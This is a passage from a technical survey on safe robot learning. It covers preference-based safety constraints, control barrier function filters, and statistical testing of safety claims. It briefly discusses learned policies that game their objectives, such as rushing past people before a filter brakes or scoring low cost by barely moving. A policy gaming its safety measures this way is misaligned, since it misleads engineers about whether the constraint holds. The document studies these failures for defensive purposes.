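The bonus on the left side then has no effect, however large it is. Preferences still affect which of the remaining options the policy chooses. If raters prefer the gripper to stay farther from the bottle, the policy can shift from +0.30 m toward +0.35 m.

The priority given to safety has to apply only to meeting a clearance threshold. If any increase in clearance counted as safer, one more millimetre would outweigh everything the raters like, and the top-ranked behaviour would be to avoid people entirely.

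A large penalty can reproduce this ordering in a ranking of clips. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that every safe clip outranks every unsafe one if the penalty K for an unsafe step satisfies

K > 2L × max |r_user|

where L is the number of steps in a clip and r_user is the reward from personal taste. For clips of 50 steps and taste rewards between −1 and 1, K must exceed 100. The bound covers the worst case, in which a clip is as unpleasant as possible throughout and the alternative is as pleasant as possible but contains one unsafe step. However, a policy that samples its actions does not always pick the one with the highest rank. For the gripper, with one step and a bonus of 2, any penalty above 4 satisfies the condition, yet at λ = 4 about 17% of choices still go left.

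Sometimes the only safe action is one that everybody dislikes, such as stopping, and strict priority requires the robot to take it. The harder case is when no action is safe, perhaps because someone moved faster than the assumed limit or because the safe set was never control-invariant. The rule "choose the best safe action" then selects nothing, so the engineer must have chosen a fallback rule in advance. Safe Score Matching, for example, guides the policy toward the actions with the highest safety value once a violation is unavoidable. If there are several constraints, the engineer also has to rank them, so that a robot carrying water spills it rather than hitting someone. Preference rewards should play no part in this decision, because the robot could otherwise choose a popular motion over one that causes a gentler collision. The robot should still log the event as a violation.

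### Asking about taste and safety separately

One way to keep safety and preference apart is to ask about them separately. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), raters first say whether each of two clips is safe, and they state a preference only if both are. The program turns the answers into target probabilities for the Bradley–Terry model. With typical settings, the target is 1 for the safe clip if only one is safe, and 0.75 for the preferred clip if both are. A target of 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1, while a target of 1 keeps increasing the difference as long as training continues.

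If there are several hazards, raters name the most severe one. In the car-racing simulation that Kazantzidis and colleagues used, hitting another car can outrank driving over a pothole, which can outrank driving on grass. They report from tests with real users that these reasons can improve safety, sometimes while reducing performance or another aspect of safety. They also argue mathematically that safety labels take precedence because they affect the network more strongly during training. But the same reward still combines preferences and safety, so a long stretch of fast driving could outweigh a moment on the grass. When there is only one type of hazard, two unsafe clips get a target of 0.5, so the network does not learn which violation is worse.

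Gong and colleagues go further and give the two kinds of label different roles in training. Their method, PreSA, needs pairs of clips with a preference about how well the robot does the task, plus a label of safe or unsafe for each clip. It learns no reward or cost model, because errors in such models can build up over a long task. Instead, it scores a clip C by how much more likely the new policy makes the clip's actions than the original policy did:

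ψ(C) = β Σ_t γ^t log( π(a_t | x_t) / p(a_t | x_t) )

With y = +1 for safe clips and −1 for unsafe ones, and z for the average score, PreSA treats S( y(ψ(C) − z) ) as the probability that the policy classifies the clip correctly. Training then solves

minimize the preference loss, subject to E[ S( y(ψ(C) − z) ) ] ≥ δ

A multiplier enforces the constraint, and the program adjusts it during training as in the budget methods.

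Satisfying this constraint guarantees much less than satisfying h(x) ≥ 0. Gong and colleagues first define an acceptable policy as one that classifies every clip correctly with probability at least δ, but the program enforces only the average over clips. They also prove that a policy's score on the recorded clips is close to its expected score on new clips, with an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. The proof assumes the new clips come from the same source as the recorded ones. A deployed robot visits its own set of states, so the result does not apply to them.

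In simulated tests with computer-generated labels, PreSA kept the average cost below the limit, which is 1 on the scale used. The tests compared PreSA with Safe RLHF, which learns separate reward and cost models.

| Task group | Safe RLHF reward | Safe RLHF cost | PreSA reward | PreSA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 0.24 | 1.50 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| BulletGym | 0.53 | 1.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| MetaDrive | 0.39 | 1.28 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

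On 3 of the 17 tasks behind these averages, PreSA still exceeded the limit. Its results depend heavily on δ. On a task in which a drone flies in a circle, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 and lowered the reward only from 0.60 to 0.54, but none of the settings tested below 0.95 met the limit.

A second experiment used real raters and two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. The raters gave task preferences, safety labels and a "general preference" that covered both, in separate sessions so that one answer would not influence another. Human evaluators who did not know which method they were watching judged 85% of PreSA's behaviour safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on the general preference alone and 63% for Safe RLHF. PreSA also did best at the task. The result supports asking raters about task preference and safety separately, though the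 gap between 85% and 77% is only about five runs if each method had 60. Evaluators also still judged 15% of PreSA's behaviour unsafe. The policies were Gaussian. For a diffusion policy, the sum over denoising steps from RoDiF could replace log(π/p), but that combination would need separate testing.

### Safety rules that many users share

People with conflicting tastes may still agree about safety. Lin and Brown tried to extract the common rule from many users' choices and apply it to a new task. They assume that the reward of user u has two parts:

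r(x, a, u) = r_user(x, a, u) + r_share(x, a)

The shared part is −K for unsafe actions and zero otherwise. The program receives only each user's choices, with no labels for safe or unsafe.

The obvious approach is to fit one Bradley–Terry reward to everyone's choices and add it to the reward for the new task. If K is large enough and data are unlimited, this reward does rank safe clips above unsafe ones. But it also absorbs the majority's taste. Lin and Brown prove that one type of user determines the whole ranking if that type supplies more than this share of the data:

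(n − 1) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of clips, and m is the smallest number of clips that this type of user ranks between any two clips on which users disagree. With n = 100 and m = 50, the threshold is 66%. With m = 0 it is 99%, but a smaller majority can also distort the reward. Lin and Brown observed a clear bias when one type of user supplied ten times as much data as the others.

Their own method combines behaviours instead of rewards:

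1. An encoder network compresses each user's choices into a code that represents that user's taste.
2. A low-level policy learns to act the way a user with a given code would like.
3. For a new task, a high-level policy picks a code at every step. It trains only on the new task's reward, with an extra term that keeps it close to the codes of real users.

Since every user avoids unsafe actions, every code should produce safe behaviour, and so should any mixture of codes. The proof requires the low-level policies to be optimal. If they are not, the bound on violations grows with their errors.

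Averaged across six simulated environments, two versions of this method committed 2% and 3% as many violations as a policy trained on the task reward alone. They earned 92% and 93% as much reward as a method that knew the true safety rule. Adding the learned reward to the task reward with equal weights resulted in 5% as many violations and 82% as much reward, relative to the same baselines. The method did worse on a task called Reach, where one version committed 17% as many violations as the policy trained on the task reward alone.

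The new method also worked well when one type of user dominated the data, with average reward and cost worsening by less than 0.02. It was more sensitive to wrong labels. As Lin and Brown reversed more labels at random, violations increased while task reward hardly changed, so an engineer looking only at task performance would not notice that the policy was breaking the safety rule more often.

The users in these experiments were computer programs that all had the same safety penalty built in. The results therefore show that the method can recover a consensus when one exists, but not whether real people have one. Collecting choices from more people also doesn't help if the clips don't let any of them see something that matters for safety, such as a robot's stopping distance.

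### Should people's choices define the constraint?

People's judgments are most valuable for requirements that nobody can write as a formula, such as how close a robot may come before its movement feels threatening. Raters may also notice hazards that the engineer missed. PACT, by contrast, needs no raters, but somebody has to write its cost functions.

The main technical objection is that people's choices only rank runs, while checking a budget requires knowing how large the costs are. Suppose nine runs have no cost and a tenth has a cost of 300. The average is 30, which exceeds a budget of 20. A learned model that gives the tenth run a cost of 100 ranks all ten runs correctly but predicts an average of 10, so the policy appears to comply.

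In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) found this kind of underestimate in practice. Their correction, PbCRL, also uses a safe or unsafe label for each run and requires the predicted cost of unsafe runs to exceed the threshold by a margin. During training, the program adjusts the margin so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share people labelled unsafe. The table shows the true average cost of the trained policies.

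| Task and limit | Trained on the true cost | Standard Bradley–Terry model | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

PbCRL stayed within all three limits. However, it assumes the labels contain no errors, and the limits again apply to averages over runs. The survey by Kim and colleagues counts alignment as evidence of safety only when it is explicitly tied to reducing hazards or avoiding unsafe states.

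For a known physical limit, such as contact energy or separation distance, the case for fixing the rule outside the learned reward is much stronger. A reviewer can inspect the formula, and it does not change when a new group of raters likes faster motions. The engineer can still use what people know by combining the two:

h(x) = min( h_fixed(x), h_learned(x) )

With this rule, people's judgments can only shrink the safe set. The smaller set needs its own check for control-invariance, because raters who find sudden stops unpleasant could otherwise forbid the manoeuvre that keeps the robot safe.

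Personal preference can also determine how a safety system intervenes. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) describes a system that lets a person steer a robot and feel safety corrections through the controls. The surroundings determine the barrier functions, while the system learns each operator's gains, which set how early and how strongly they feel a correction. These gains play the same role as p₁ and p₂ in a higher-order CBF, where a poor choice can leave the filter without a solution, so the engineer has to limit the range of personal settings.

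### Collecting preferences with the filter switched on

If raters watch a real robot near people, the filter has to stay on to protect those people. Keeping the filter on also makes the clips more relevant, because raters compare motions the deployed robot will perform. In the gripper example, they would see only right-hand passes, so their choices couldn't directly give the left side a bonus.

But the learned reward would then have no data about the left side, so its value there could be high or low. The CBF-RL policies trained with a filter but no penalty had a similar gap, which became apparent when the filter was turned off. Yang and colleagues also warn that a filter can restrict exploration so much that a complex robot never finds efficient ways to move.

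The filter can also cause the program to credit the wrong action. Suppose the policy proposes −0.30 m, the filter changes it to +0.10 m, and raters like the result. RoDiF's loss uses the recorded denoising sequence, which ends at the proposal. Training on that sequence would make the unsafe proposal more likely, even though raters liked the filter's action. The program should therefore record both actions and attribute the preference to the executed one. It would also need a new noise sequence for that action, since the policy never generated it.

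Raters may also dislike the filter's interventions. If they mark down every run where the robot brakes, the policy might learn to stay well away from people, which would be useful, or to rush past them before the braking starts. Asking raters to score the task and safety separately makes rushing less likely but does not rule it out.

PreSA and PbCRL both need examples of unsafe behaviour, which a working filter prevents. Simulation can supply these examples without putting anyone at risk. Kazantzidis and colleagues have a person steer through a learned simulator and deliberately visit unsafe states, and raters then judge clips from those runs. An engineer can collect safety labels this way with the filter off, and collect style preferences with the filter on, so that raters judge style only on motions the finished robot will be allowed to make.

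## Testing whether the constraint really holds

A reviewer should start with the assumptions behind a safety claim, because they determine what the later tests have to check.

### List the assumptions

The engineer should state each assumption as a number, with its unit and the measurement behind it. The list has to answer at least these questions:

- How far can the robot's real motion differ from the model's prediction in one control step, including when it carries a heavy object?
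- What is the largest error in a measured position, and what happens if the system does not detect an object at all?
- How fast can people and objects move and accelerate?
- How old can a measurement be by the time the motors respond to it?
- Does the solver return a valid command before the deadline at every step, and what does the robot do if it doesn't?

Some assumptions are easy to overlook. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) points out that standard CBF filters implicitly assume full perception of the surroundings. The constraint may also cover only the gripper. This is the case in *Your Model Already Knows*, where the robot's elbow and upper arm still occasionally hit things.

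Ordinary logs are enough to test the first assumption. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a filter that subtracts a margin c from the predicted safety value:

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state)

where γ, between 0 and 1, limits how fast h may fall. The real robot obeys the same limit without the margin, as long as its actual h after the step is no more than c below the prediction. A program can log this difference at every step. A single value above c disproves the assumption, even if the robot hit nothing.

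### Match the evidence to the promise

A guarantee about average constraint cost requires an estimate of the average with a confidence limit. A guarantee about the probability of a violation per run requires a count of the runs with at least one violation. A guarantee that the constraint holds at every moment requires a proof and evidence for the proof's assumptions, because no set of test runs includes every future moment.

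Testing a guarantee that must hold at every moment also requires measurements fast enough to catch brief violations. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored simulated runs of 24 vision-language-action models against limits on contact force, tilt and other quantities. When a tabletop run broke a force limit, the longest stretch above it typically lasted a single control step. According to the survey by Kim and colleagues, one existing method counts a run as a failure only if the force stays above 30 N for three steps in a row. A rule like that would miss at least half of the tabletop runs that broke a force limit.

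### Measurements that mislead

A robot's executed motion can violate a constraint that its plan satisfies, so the reviewer should ask for violations to be measured in the executed motion. Three other common measurements also have problems.

A policy can complete a task and still violate a constraint. In the kitchen tasks that Fan and colleagues scored, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one rule, depending on the policy. One policy completed 81.9% of its runs and another 43.1%, but they avoided violations in almost the same share of runs, 50.1% and 52.0%. Some of the rules are strict (pushing an uninvolved object more than 5 mm counts as a violation), so these figures don't measure serious accidents.

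A robot can achieve a low average cost by doing nothing. Tetteh and Fleming found that none of their simulated racing policies completed the route, and that lower cost largely reflected less distance travelled. In their hardest driving setting, training with CLIP signals reduced very costly episodes, but 28.6% of episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without CLIP. Part of the apparent safety gain may therefore come from cars that hardly moved.

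A filter's results with one policy may not carry over to another. With the same filter and the same ordinary demonstrations, Huang and colleagues measured a safe success rate of 5% with π0.5 and 40% with GR00T. Even retraining the same policy can change the result. Tetteh and Fleming trained two sets of policies with the same settings, and the two sets' rates of episodes with very high cost differed by 7 to 8 percentage points. According to *Physical AI*, a change in control rate or observation history also changes the system under test.

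### What to measure instead

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Safe success | share of all runs that complete the task with h ≥ 0 throughout |
| Worst violation | largest value of −h(x) at any moment of any run, or zero if h never becomes negative |
| Intervention rate | share of control steps in which the filter changes the policy's command |
| Intervention size | distance between the policy's command and the executed one, as a median and a maximum |
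| Worst-case computation time | longest time from sensor reading to finished command, with the share of steps that miss the deadline |

The safe success rate should be reported with the violation rate, because a robot that stops safely and one that hits someone both count as failures. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) deliberately combine the two so that a policy can't look safe by ending its runs early. Their combined figure is useful for deciding whether to accept a policy, but it doesn't show what went wrong. Counting only unsafe successes misses unsafe runs that fail. OpenVLA-7B had the fewest unsafe successes on the tabletop tasks, largely because many of its unsafe runs also failed.

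The worst violation separates a light touch from a dangerous blow. Fan and colleagues put different kinds of violation on one scale:

depth = min( 1, excess over the limit / (severe level − limit) )

With a limit of 200 N and a severe level of 400 N, a contact of 201 N scores 0.005 and one of 500 N scores 1. In the kitchen tasks, the policy with the fewest unsafe successes had the worst average score. Contacts of 400 N and 4,000 N both score 1, so a reviewer should also see the force in newtons.

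The rate and size of interventions show how much the robot depends on its filter. In the gripper example, the filter moves every unsafe offset to the nearest safe one. It changes 60% of decisions, typically by 0.40 m. The constraint may still hold, but the policy is clearly unsuited to the situation.

An average computation time doesn't show that a filter meets its deadline at every step. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* averaged 49.3 milliseconds per step, with a deadline of 50 milliseconds. Some steps probably took longer, but the paper reports no maximum. Even if it did, later steps could exceed the longest time measured in a test, so the program needs a timer that triggers a safe fallback when a step runs past the deadline.

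### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a robot completes n independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate per run is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Clean runs | Highest violation rate compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
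| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Thirty clean runs are weak evidence that a constraint holds, because a robot that violates it in one run out of a hundred has a 74% chance of passing such a test. Even one hundred clean runs do not show that the average cost stays within 25, a generous budget that many simulated tests use. Violations could still occur in 3% of runs, and if each of those runs could incur a cost of up to 1,000, the average could be as high as 30.

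Supporting a violation rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a violation. At one minute each, that is 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous testing. For 99% confidence, the number rises to about 46,000. If one violation occurs during the test, 95% confidence takes about 47,000 runs in total. The target has a precedent, since *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) mentions the same figure, per demand, for the safety protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in Britain.

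Some reports use one-sided bounds and others use two-sided ones. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the survey *Physical AI* gives a two-sided lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, so the failure rate could be as high as 16.8%. The table uses a one-sided bound, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 13.9%.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the robot's future work. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. Suppose an engineer does 100 runs in ten table layouts, and the result depends entirely on the layout. The test then contains only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26% instead of 3%. GS and colleagues avoid this correlation in simulation by drawing a new starting state and new noise for every run.

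The tests provide even less evidence about rare hazards. If a person's arm is on the table in only 5 of 100 clean runs, the bound for runs with an arm present is 45%. The reviewer should ask for a separate count for each hazard.

Stopping a test once the results look good also invalidates the bound. If a robot violates its constraint in 10% of runs, a team that repeats a 30-run test up to five times and reports only a test with no violations has about a 20% chance of getting one. The team should fix the number of runs in advance or use a sequential test, which accounts for early stopping. If the team changes the policy after a violation, it should restart the count of runs.

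Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but the resulting bound applies to the simulator rather than the real robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses this by combining simulated runs with fewer real ones. Contact forces need particular care in simulation. Fan and colleagues note that their simulator computes contact once per step, which smooths out short, hard impacts.

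### What a proof adds, and how it fails

A proof covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, including situations nobody tested. The engineer can then test those assumptions by measuring braking distances, position errors and delays, and looking for values outside the limits assumed in the proof, instead of waiting for a one-in-10,000 collision. Each run yields thousands of these measurements, though they can't prove that a larger error will never occur.

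When one of its assumptions is false, a filter can satisfy its own condition at every step while the robot still hits things. In *Your Model Already Knows*, this happened to the version of AEGIS that never updates the obstacle's position. The table shows the share of runs with a collision in four groups of tasks with moving obstacles.

| Task group | No filter | Position measured once | Position updated at every step |
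|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.5% | 62.0% | 29.0% |
| Object | 48.5% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Goal | 90.0% | 90.5% | 30.5% |
| Long | 82.0% | 80.5% | 34.0% |

In three of the four groups, the filter with the old position was practically useless. Updating the position helped a lot, but between 14% and 34% of runs still had a collision. The paper attributes the remaining collisions to perception errors and unprotected parts of the arm, among other causes.

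### Tests designed to break the guarantee

Randomly chosen runs seldom put much strain on the assumptions, so the reviewer should also ask for tests that do so deliberately.

*Blocking the preferred mode.* The engineer samples the policy to find which route it favours, then puts an obstacle on it. For the gripper, that means placing an arm on the left. The engineer should then repeat the test with the arm on the right, since training may have taught the policy to avoid one side regardless of where the arm is. Huang and colleagues used two obstacles in a harder version of their blocked-path test. With the filter on, π0.5 never completed this version safely after ordinary training, but did so in more than half of runs after training on more varied demonstrations.

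*Moving the constraint.* The test should move an object just after the policy has generated a chunk, so that the robot is following an out-of-date plan. In the table above, the filter that used the obstacles' old positions failed even though the obstacles moved more slowly than the arm.

The engineer adds delay to the sensor readings in small steps, up to the stated limit and beyond it. Smoothing a noisy signal also adds delay. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) shows that this delay can let the real state cross the boundary while the smoothed value still looks safe. For example, if smoothing delays a distance measurement by 0.1 s, a hand approaching at 1.6 m/s can be 0.06 m past the boundary while the program still calculates 0.10 m of clearance.

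The reviewer can make two constraints conflict by moving two padded dummies toward the gripper from opposite sides, so that no command satisfies both constraints. The reviewer should check that the program detects the conflict, that the robot carries out its fallback, and that the log records both. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* commands an emergency stop in this case, but stopping may not prevent contact if both obstacles keep moving. The engineer should state before the test what contact is acceptable.

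Changing the dynamics can test whether the constraint holds when the model is wrong. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested a filter in 16 new layouts at 4 m/s, with less friction than its models assumed. At 85% of the assumed friction, the planner alone was unsafe in three layouts and the filtered system in none. At 70%, the planner alone was unsafe in seven and the filtered system in one. The share of steps in which the solver used slack rose from 0.16% to 1.4% at 85% friction and 1.0% at 70%. Logging slack can therefore reveal a wrong model even in runs that look safe.

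A wider search can vary several errors at once. GS and colleagues test a policy over a grid of sensor and actuator noise levels and approve only the combinations where the upper bound on failures is low enough. Their method needs no access to the policy's neural network, so it also works for policies that run in a provider's cloud. Random noise is still unlikely to produce the worst sequence of errors, so the grid doesn't replace the targeted tests.

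### What the benchmarks and standards cover

Most of the safety benchmarks surveyed by Kim and colleagues assess a robot's plans or whether it refuses dangerous instructions, not how it physically moves. Kim and colleagues warn that a robot with a verified plan can still make unsafe contact. SafeLIBERO, the benchmark used to test AEGIS, measures collisions during movement, but its original version has only stationary obstacles.

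*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes moving obstacles and simulated human hands holding objects. Any violation ends the run as a failure, so the success rate counts only runs without violations, and the benchmark can't measure how bad a violation would have become. π0.5, which had the best overall results, reached 58.7% on the tasks with moving hands. Changing the layout of a tabletop scene raised its collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%, a larger increase than visual noise or unfamiliar objects caused. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation cannot fully capture real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable human behaviour.

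SafeVLA-Bench measures the depth of violations, but its scenes contain no people. In a small test on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe. In one kitchen task, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, so the problem may be the task rather than the policies. *SafeStage* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping only tasks that a robot can complete safely. This makes its scores fairer but excludes cases where a robot needs its fallback. SafeStage's automatic checks found 98.8% of the violations that human reviewers saw in 240 recorded runs, though the reviewers may have missed brief contacts.

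No benchmark score shows that a robot meets the industrial standards. Fan and colleagues take their 200 N limit from ISO/TS 15066 but state that they use it as a proxy in simulation, not as a certification threshold. The standard's separation formula includes stopping distance, delay and measurement error but not how the controller chooses its actions, so a learned policy has to keep the same distance as a hand-written program. The reviewer needs measurements of those quantities on the installed robot, and evidence that the protective stop works whatever the policy commands.

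Kim and colleagues also call for clear rules on when a change to the robot, its sensors or its policy requires new validation. If an engineer fine-tunes the policy, a proof for a filter that checks every command can remain valid, provided the proof's assumptions do not depend on the policy. But the engineer has to measure the number of clean runs, the safe success rate and the intervention rate again, because the earlier figures describe the old policy.
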